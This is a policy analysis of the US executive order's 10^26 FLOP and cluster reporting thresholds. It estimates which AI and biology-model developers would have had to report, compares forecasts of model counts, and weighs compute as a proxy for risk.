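| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, China | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | Trained January to June 2023 |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, United States | Over 10^24 | Over 10 | Announced June 2024 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, United States | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | Released February 2025 |

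**xTrimoPGLM-100B** is a protein model with 100 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. The formula from the Llama case therefore gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. In early 2024, it was the only model researchers could identify above the biology threshold. But its developers were Chinese and finished training it four months before Biden signed the order, so it isn't evidence of who had to report in the United States.

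**ESM3** is the American model that clearly crossed the threshold for biological models. It generates new proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, is a New York startup (McKay, *EvolutionaryScale Emerges from Stealth with ESM3, the Largest Protein Language Model*) whose founders came from a protein research team that Meta disbanded in August 2023 (Goldman, 2024, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*). The company's announcement, *ESM3*, gives the model's training compute as more than 10^24 FLOP.

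It is unclear whether EvolutionaryScale reported ESM3. In the announcement, the company committed to keeping "stakeholders in government" informed, but didn't mention the executive order or a filing. The company came out of stealth five months after BIS sent its survey, so BIS may not have known to include it.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, released the DNA model **Evo 2** on 19 February 2025, 30 days after the revocation. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The biology threshold of 10^23 is less than 5 percent of that total. Unless Arc did more than 95 percent of the training in the 30 days after the revocation, the run passed the threshold while the order was in force.

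It is less clear that a nonprofit had to report, because the order refers to "companies". BIS's draft would have settled this by defining a company to include research centers and academic institutions. But it left biology models to "a separate survey", so neither American developer would have had to include them in the quarterly notices. The order's interim threshold still applied to both developers.

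The word "primarily" excluded most general-purpose models from the lower threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a 2022 language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, partly on protein data. Biological data was a minority of its training data, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. A developer could likewise have trained a general model with 10^25 FLOP on data that included all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, without having to report it. Epoch AI thought this might be a gap in the order, since such a model could match or outperform a smaller specialized one that did have to be reported.

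The count of two American developers is probably a minimum. More than a dozen biology models were within a factor of ten of the threshold when Epoch AI made its count, and some developers don't publish their compute.

### How many chips made a reportable cluster

The order also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The machines had to be in a single data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The number of chips this takes depends on a detail that the order left out, the number format:

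| Reading of "theoretical maximum" | Peak speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

BIS's draft excluded the last row by specifying performance "without sparsity", but it left open whether to use the 16-bit or 8-bit figure. The 8-bit reading seems more natural, because a chip's theoretical maximum is its speed in the fastest format that works for training, and developers can train in 8-bit.

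The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic matters for xAI's Colossus. With exactly 100,000 H100s, it had a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, one percent short of the threshold. Its 8-bit peak was nearly twice the threshold. By March 2025 the cluster had 200,000 chips and reached 2.0 × 10^20 even in 16-bit, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025). xAI was already planning that expansion in January, and the draft rule covered clusters that a company planned to acquire within six months. So on any reasonable reading, xAI had a cluster to report.

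The test was theoretical capacity, so xAI had to count all the chips at the site, including those it could not yet power. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* describes a grid connection of only 8 megawatts at the start, supplemented by gas turbines, while the first 100,000 chips needed about 150 megawatts.

No other cluster is known to have passed the threshold by January 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* treats 1,000 H100s as one percent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024, which implies that the largest known cluster had about 100,000. The copy of Epoch AI's data in *Power & grid demand* lists two more clusters of that size, one owned by Meta and one belonging to Microsoft and OpenAI at Goodyear, Arizona. But it gives no dates, and Goodyear had the equivalent of only about 29,000 H100s until mid-January 2025.

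Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, too few to reach the cluster reporting threshold unless sparsity is counted. Its listed 100,000-chip cluster could have been running in January 2025 or still under construction. The difference matters little for reporting, because companies had to report clusters they were developing as well as those they had.

Whether Google had to report is even harder to determine. Its TPU v5p chips are slower than H100s, and in 16-bit arithmetic it would have needed about 218,000 of them in a single data center, or 24 of the groups it used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reach the threshold for reporting a cluster. Google spread that training over several data centers, so it could have had enormous total capacity without any one site above the threshold. BIS's draft replaced the single-site condition with a requirement for a faster network, 300 gigabits per second, which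 might have covered linked buildings. Google's absence from lists of clusters doesn't prove much. Pilz and colleagues note that Google hardly publicizes where it deploys its chips, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* says that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity.

Even a complete list of such clusters would not have identified every developer with a large model. The 29,000 H100s at Goodyear, for example, were well below the cluster threshold in either format, but enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes the same point in general terms, but argues that the threshold would still have helped the government identify the main owners of computing power, which include cloud companies that rent chips to others. The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a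 model above 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size, and Commerce had done so by the end of January 2024. The government could have learned of a Chinese developer's run on rented American chips through such a rule, though no Chinese model of the period is known to have come close to 10^26 operations.

### The tally for January 2025

The table shows each developer's reporting status on 20 January 2025, just before the order was revoked. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP for the first five developers and 10^23 for the two biology developers. "Any trigger" also includes training runs planned for the next six months and computing clusters.

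| Developer | Released model above the threshold | Run above the threshold, finished or under way | Any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Unlikely | Near certain | Near certain |
| OpenAI | Unlikely | Probable | Near certain |
| Google | Unlikely | Unresolved | Probable |
| Anthropic | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unresolved |
| Meta | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probable |
| EvolutionaryScale | Probable | Near certain | Near certain |
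| Arc Institute | Unlikely | Near certain | Probable |

xAI qualifies through both Grok 3 and Colossus. OpenAI moves from probable to near certain in the last column because it could qualify in several ways. It would have escaped only if GPT-4.5 had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI had never meant it to go higher, and the company had no larger run planned before mid-July.

Google's middle column is uncertain because of the doubt about Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google could also have qualified through its next models or its data centers, and it would be surprising if none of the three applied. Meta's entry depends mostly on the 100,000-chip cluster, and would change to "unresolved" if Meta began building that cluster after January.

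Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 probably didn't cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the company expected its future models to be much bigger. It would have had to report any plan to start a training run above the threshold by July 2025. Its December 2026 statement about that year's models makes such a plan less likely but doesn't rule it out.

EvolutionaryScale probably released its model, but this isn't certain because the company published the weights of a much smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, and offered limited access to "some" of its other models.

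The three columns give quite different counts:

- **Released models.** No developer had released a general-purpose model known to be above 10^26 FLOP. One biology model, ESM3, had probably been released above its lower threshold.
- **Runs finished or under way.** At 10^26 FLOP, one developer is near certain and the best estimate is two, or three if Google's run crossed. Two biology developers had passed 10^23.
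- **Any trigger.** Three developers are near certain, six are at least probable, and Anthropic would make seven.

BIS's range of zero to 15 isn't directly comparable with the last count, because BIS left out biology models and included companies that only owned clusters. Without the biology developers, the best estimate is four: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Microsoft may well count too, as the owner of Goodyear, if it planned a large enough expansion there. Other cloud companies could bring the total closer to 15.

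## How quickly coverage would have widened

The reporting threshold was fixed, while developers were increasing the compute of their largest training runs several-fold each year, so the order would have covered more models every year if Trump had left it in place. One forecast from spring 2025 put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP released by the end of 2026 at 24, and another put it at about 30. The true number is probably lower. The largest known run is hardly bigger than Grok 3, because developers found ways to improve their models that needed less compute.

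### The trend in the largest runs

Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. In a newer summary, it estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six.

GPT-4, released in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, makes a convenient starting point. At 4.6-fold growth, the time needed to reach the threshold is:

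ln(10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25)) ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 1.02 years

On this trend, a model above 10^26 FLOP should have come out in late March 2024. The first known one, Grok 3, came out on 17 February 2025, about eleven months later. The exact growth rate makes little difference to the expected date, since fourfold growth gives late April 2024 and sixfold growth gives late January 2024.

By the day of Grok 3's release, the same trend had reached 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of the 3 to 5 × 10^26 range that best fits the evidence on that model. The largest released models had stayed between 2 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for almost two years before xAI closed the gap with the trend in a single model. A long-run trend can therefore be right about the size of the largest run and still miss the date of a crossing by a year, which is a large error in a forecast where the number of models triples annually.

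### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast on 30 May 2025. It combines six inputs:

- the cost of the largest training cluster
- the computing speed that a dollar buys
- the length of the largest training run
- the number of notable models that developers release each year
- the number of those models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute
- the historical spread of training compute across models, relative to the largest.

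The cost, the speed per dollar and the length of the run together give the size of the largest run. Epoch AI put the leading cluster at about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and the price of an H100, with its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days, Epoch AI's starting value, at 40 percent of peak speed gives:

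83,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.6 × 10^6) ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is close to the lower estimates for Grok 3. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year, computing speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold, and training runs get 13 percent longer. Together, these increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold.

The other inputs determine the number of smaller runs. Epoch AI expressed the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run, then adjusted the top of the distribution of these fractions to match the number of near-frontier models it expected. For each future year, it drew a random value from the distribution for every model it expected developers to release and counted how many models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

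The number of models above the threshold rises quickly because the threshold is fixed while training compute grows. If the largest run takes 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, another model needs about a third of that to cross. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, that share falls to 7 or 8 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. Epoch AI expected 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount for a notable model by 2030.

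Epoch AI ran the calculation for three scenarios, which differ in these assumptions about 2030:

| Input in 2030 | Low scenario | Median scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The median scenario extrapolates past trends. In the low scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop expanding, and only one or two developers keep up that level of spending. The high scenario assumes that investors expect trillions in revenue from AI within a decade. Epoch AI first used $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the high one, but lowered both because total electricity demand looked too high. The $200 billion figure is somewhat inconsistent with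 threefold annual growth, since reaching it from $3 billion in five years requires only 2.3-fold annual growth.

Epoch AI tested the method by fitting a simplified version to data up to 2022 and comparing its predictions with the actual counts for 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. An error of five is about 2% of a forecast of 235 models, but half of a forecast of ten.

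### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published their forecast five weeks before Epoch AI's, with a method that starts from the total supply of computing power instead of the largest run. It has four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside a share for training released models: 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers and to experiments.
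3. Divide the training share among size classes, each covering a factor of ten, in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.
4. Draw models at random from each class until they have used up its compute, then count those above the threshold. Repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The growth rate of 4.1 is a weighted average of two estimates. One is the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute observed in Epoch AI's data, and the other is the 3.4-fold growth projected in an outside analysis of chip production and spending. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and acknowledged that this choice was subjective.

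The 2023 data illustrate the third step. The models in the data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total that year, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra alone used 5 × 10^25, or 37 percent. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini's compute, including Gemini itself, accounted for 90 percent, and the next size class accounted for about 9 percent.

The result depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute goes to the largest model. If that model takes half, at most two runs of its size are possible, and if it takes 5 percent, at most 20 are. Past shares varied so much that Kumar and Manning's simulation draws the share from a range of 5 to 50 percent.

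"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projected 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. It projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, the lower threshold used in the European Union's AI Act, with an interval of 103 to 306. About 30 models were above the EU threshold in April 2025.

### Where the forecasts differ

Epoch AI gives its totals for the start of each year and Kumar and Manning give theirs for the end, so the dates have to be aligned to compare them. For example, both forecasts give about 80 models for "2028", but Epoch AI's total is for a year earlier. The table shows cumulative releases above 10^26 FLOP.

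| Date | Epoch AI, median (low and high scenarios) | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | About 30 (10 and 80) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028 | – | 81 (45–148) |
| End of 2029 | 235 (61 and 528) | – |

The medians are close for 2025 and 2026 and then diverge, mostly because of the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply that this run uses about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 10^27 in 2026. In 2027 the share of compute that goes to training falls from 40 to 30 percent, so the largest run grows only about threefold, to 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI's trend passes 3 × 10^27 during 2026. When the largest run is bigger, more of the models below it also exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also assumes that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18 percent annually, while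 Kumar and Manning derive the number of models from the compute available.

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they define a model the same way. A model is notable if it is highly cited, widely used, costly to train, historically important or the best at some task when it appears. Most models near the top of the compute range qualify, so this filter has little effect on the count at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the first few years.

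How post-trained versions are counted matters more. Epoch AI counts only models with a new training run above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model under this rule because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Kumar and Manning also exclude companies that modify someone else's model, and warn that a regulator who included them would get a higher number. Draft European guidelines treated a modified model as separate only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute.

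Both forecasts include models from China, which the draft rule left out, and omit models that companies never released, which the rule covered. Neither therefore directly estimates what BIS would have had to handle.

### Grok 4, GPT-5 and the turn away from larger runs

After Grok 3, the size of the largest publicly known training run grew very slowly. The largest run known to Epoch AI in 2026 was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Epoch AI's listed figure for Grok 3. If the trend of 4.6-fold growth a year from GPT-4 had continued, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by early December 2026, twelve times as much as Grok 4.

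Part of that gap may be missing information, since developers have published almost nothing about the compute of their latest models. But OpenAI's change of direction, the best documented, was real. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5. Transformer noted that another hundredfold increase in compute in the GPT series would have required around 10^27 FLOP.

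One of the two reasons Transformer gives for the change is a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 40 percent of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to finish it. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and You thought that tying up so many for one model "would be pretty irresponsible".

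The shortage explains why nobody trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but not why a developer would stay below 10^26. A 10^26 run would have occupied a fifth of OpenAI's estimated stock for about a month.

The other reason, which applies at both sizes, is that companies had found that reinforcement learning could improve models about as much as a larger pretraining run, at a small fraction of the cost. They also put a lot of compute into experiments that made training more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers were making faster progress while the largest known run stayed about the same size, so they had little reason to pay for a bigger one.

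By 2026 hardware was no longer much of an obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest site that Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days and 10^27 in six weeks.

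The spending assumption in Epoch AI's forecast held up well. It had spending triple each year, from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $27 billion at the start of 2027. New Carlisle has already passed that, although its $35 billion cost may include buildings and power equipment that the forecast left out. The weak assumption was that the largest cluster would be used to train a single model for about 100 days or more. Anthropic can use the largest known site, yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

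Epoch AI had said that its forecast did not model better training methods. It reasoned that such methods might even encourage investment by making the next generation of models more valuable. Spending did keep rising, but much of the extra compute evidently went to uses other than larger training runs.

The pause may be temporary. Transformer also reported that post-training had grown until its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that it could keep growing so fast for much more than a year. Josh You expected the next pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027. Anthropic has since delayed its next large run until that year.

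### How many models have crossed

No complete count of models above 10^26 FLOP exists for 2026. Epoch AI's list of large models shows two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but it includes nothing released after about mid-2025 and is missing both Grok 4 and GPT-5. Adding Grok 4 makes three models from two developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts estimated "only a few models" to be above the threshold.

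Kumar and Manning had already counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, citing Epoch AI. They did not name the models, but the second was most likely GPT-4.5, since Opus 4 did not come out until May. Epoch AI's list now places GPT-4.5 below the threshold, so even a count of two has depended on when it was made.

The table gives the main candidates released since February 2025, with an assessment based on all the evidence instead of the listed figure alone.

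| Model | Released | Public estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Near certain |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probable |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | None | Unresolved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None | Unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Unlikely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Near certain |
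| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None, but less than GPT-4.5 | Unresolved |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | None | Unresolved |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3 × 10^26 (a supposition by Nesov) | Unresolved |

Eight of these models came out in 2025. If GPT-4.5 has an 80 percent chance of having crossed, Opus 4 has a 30 percent chance, and the four unresolved models have a 50 percent chance each, the expected total for the end of 2025 is about five, counting both Grok models as having crossed. That is within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11, but below their median of seven and half of Epoch AI's median of ten. If all eight crossed, the total would fall between the two medians.

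Grok 4 may not count as a separate model. Its estimated compute is so close to Grok 3's that xAI could have built it from the same pretraining run by adding reinforcement learning. Under Epoch AI's rule, the two would then count as one model. Transformer describes Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any other model, which suggests a separate run but would also fit a longer version of the earlier one.

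The gap is probably wider for 2026. To reach the forecast medians of 24 and 30, developers would have had to release about 19 to 25 more models above the threshold within a year, each with its own large training run. If OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic each released two, the total would be about 15, which is above Epoch AI's low scenario of ten and near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38. That assumption is generous, because one of the five has said that most of its models stayed below the threshold.

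Both central forecasts were therefore probably too high, by a modest amount for 2025 and perhaps by a factor of two for 2026. The low ends of both could still turn out to be right. Companies have not published the figures needed for a firmer conclusion. The three models with a listed figure above the threshold are not a fair test of the forecasts, because models without a listed figure may also have crossed it.

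### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan's statement lowers the count by removing most of the 2026 releases by Anthropic, a leading developer. If the old trend had continued, the largest training run of late 2026 would have used more than 60 times as much compute as any Claude model below the threshold, including those that advanced the capability frontier.

The disclosure is weaker evidence about the number of training runs than it seems, because "most models" refers to releases. A company can release several models from one pretraining run, as Anthropic apparently did with three versions of Claude Sonnet. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, not a newly pretrained model. If he is right and both are above 10^26 FLOP, they would count as two Anthropic releases but only one model in either forecast.

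Nesov also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep pretraining the same base model between releases. That makes the count even harder, because a base model could be below the threshold at its first release and above it two versions later, without any single new run of 10^26 operations. A rule would catch the crossing only if it added up all the compute behind a model, rather than counting only new runs.

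Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. If post-training now uses about as much compute as pretraining, a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining could total 1.2 × 10^26. BIS meant to count both stages. SB 53, a California law with the same threshold, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An official count could therefore have risen somewhat faster than a count of large pretraining runs. But Anthropic's totals already include reinforcement learning, so counting it can't bring the company's smaller models back over the threshold.

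### More models or more developers

A tenfold rise in the number of models would not have meant ten times as many companies reporting, and under BIS's draft each company would have declared its covered runs together in its quarterly notice. Thirty models from six developers would have produced six notices a quarter, although BIS would have had more to ask about in each.

Epoch AI forecast the number of models but not the number of developers, which it named as a priority for later work. Its low scenario has 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, even though only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, and pointed to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Of those three, only xAI is known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP.

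The models in the table above come from four developers: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first three, along with Meta, had probably met some condition for reporting by January 2025. Almost two years later, Anthropic is the only clear candidate to join them among American companies, and it would do so only if a model such as Fable 5 crossed the threshold or the company planned a training run that would cross it.

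Other companies could have joined them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. A run above 10^26 FLOP is also getting cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $140 million in 2025. If computing speed per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the same run will cost about $64 million in 2028 and $38 million in 2030. Many more companies could then afford one, though this change would be much slower than the growth in model counts in the forecasts.

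The order's separate threshold for computing clusters would probably have brought in new companies sooner. In January 2025, only Colossus was known to be near or above the cluster threshold, but New Carlisle now has about seven times the required computing power, even in 16-bit arithmetic. Amazon owns New Carlisle and has no model known to have crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

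## Whether the threshold covered the most capable models

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, every leading publicly available model had probably been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which used much more training compute, came out over the next six weeks, but neither led on benchmarks overall. The threshold therefore didn't cover the most capable released models of early 2025. This is a serious defect if the threshold was meant to monitor the most capable systems, but a smaller one if it was meant to give early warning of very large training runs.

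### Scores in January and February 2025

Developers tested their models on different benchmarks and under different conditions, so their launch announcements are hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the models on one scale, where the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculated these scores later, so they are a better guide to what the models could do than to what officials could have known at the time.

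| Model | Released | Index score (uncertainty range) | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | Over 10^25, no figure | Unlikely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Unlikely |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.0 (135.7–142.8) | Probably under 10^25 | Very unlikely |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 (135.2–141.2) | 3.3 × 10^24 for its base model | Very unlikely |
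| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | Near certain |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) | 1 to 3 × 10^26 | Probable |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 135.3 (128.9–137.5) | None | Unresolved |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Unlikely |

Most of the score ranges overlap, so models with neighboring scores are too close to rank. But o1's whole range lies above GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI probably used more compute to train GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's R1, released on the day of the revocation, scores about the same as Grok 3, although xAI used roughly 90 to 150 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores below both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

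The comparison isn't exact, because the top four models all reasoned at length before answering, while the Grok 3 entry dates from April 2025 and is probably the ordinary version, not one of the reasoning versions that xAI announced in February. Among models that answer directly, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 score highest. Extra compute still produced a better model, but reinforcement learning produced a bigger improvement. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.8. GPT-4.5 scores about 7 points higher, and o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o or a very similar model, scores about 12 points higher.

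*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and finds that a model's score predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By the paper's formula, the gap between o1 and GPT-4.5 means that o1 could handle tasks about twice as long.

OpenAI probably had to report GPT-4.5 to the US government, but the interim test did not require it to share safety results for o1, its more capable model. Anthropic may have had nothing to report. DeepSeek was outside the rule at any threshold because it is a Chinese company.

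### The case for 10^26

Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. That is about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so the drafters can hardly have meant it to cover models already on the market. The order also allowed the Commerce Secretary to change the threshold.

The threshold worked reasonably well as an early warning of the next generation of models, since BIS's draft reporting schedule would have given the government advance notice of Grok 3 and probably of GPT-4.5. But the largest improvement of 2024 came from o1, which a rule based on the size of the training run was unlikely to flag.

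Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a fuller argument for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the number before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model that already exists. A cloud company can check the number without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game. If a developer cuts compute to avoid a rule and keeps its training methods the same, it gets a weaker model, but it might lower its score on one benchmark without making the model much weaker.

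Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including tests of what it can do, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose. The user count helps the regulator choose which platforms to examine, though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

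This argument works better for a low threshold than for a high one. The second-stage tests will clear any harmless models the filter lets through, but a dangerous model it leaves out never reaches those tests.

Heim and Koessler also hold that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should have a higher threshold. The US and the EU did the reverse. The US order mainly required developers to provide information, while the EU's AI Act, with its lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. By this principle, either the US threshold was too high or the EU's is too low.

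The strongest argument for the 10^26 threshold is that it spared small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of that size would cost $70 million, assuming an H100 costs $1.80 per hour. Their estimate implies that the chips run at 72 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is faster than real runs achieve, so the $140 million figure used for the Claude models is more realistic. Almost no startups or universities could afford either amount.

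The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told BIS in 2024 that the rule could burden open-source projects. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, also warned that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models. The objection about open-source projects was weak at the time, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights, took less than half of 10^26 FLOP to train, and Meta could easily have afforded the paperwork. By the time BIS's rule lapsed, however, the threshold was missing high-performing models, as Omaar had warned. It is hard to address both objections, because lowering the threshold to include more of these models would also bring in more open-source projects.

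### How better methods lower the compute needed

According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the researcher Sara Hooker questioned in a 2024 paper whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. The second criticism is easier to test because it depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that speed in two steps. They first measured how much capability rises with compute when a developer keeps its methods the same. For this they used three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. On average, the capability score rose by 0.168 when the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. They then measured how much leading models improved each year after allowing for changes in compute, and got 0.297. Together, the two numbers give the yearly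 saving:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

A given capability therefore takes about six times less compute each year. After two years the saving is 6 × 6 = 36, so a capability that once needed 10^26 operations needs:

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If the drafters of Biden's executive order had a particular level of capability in mind in October 2023, a developer could have reached it in October 2025 with less than 3 percent of the threshold compute. That amount would also have been well below the EU's threshold.

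The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the estimated benefit of extra compute differs among the three Llama families. They also assume that savings are the same at every scale, though none of the twelve Llama models used as much as 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
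|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | 10^26 | Never |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50-fold | Top of the range | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The bottom of the range is hard to believe. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. The March 2025 update of V3 scores 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

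Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains are a problem, but they think Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what a threshold is for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to update the number. The US experience doesn't support this. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP when the executive order was signed required only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the day it was revoked, and BIS had not yet finished its first rule.

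However, whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover any model that reaches a certain level of danger, it should fall as fast as methods improve. A threshold meant to cover the leading models should track the compute used to train them, which would have meant raising it for most of the past decade. The Biden order defined its models by the dangerous things they could do, which suggests the first purpose.

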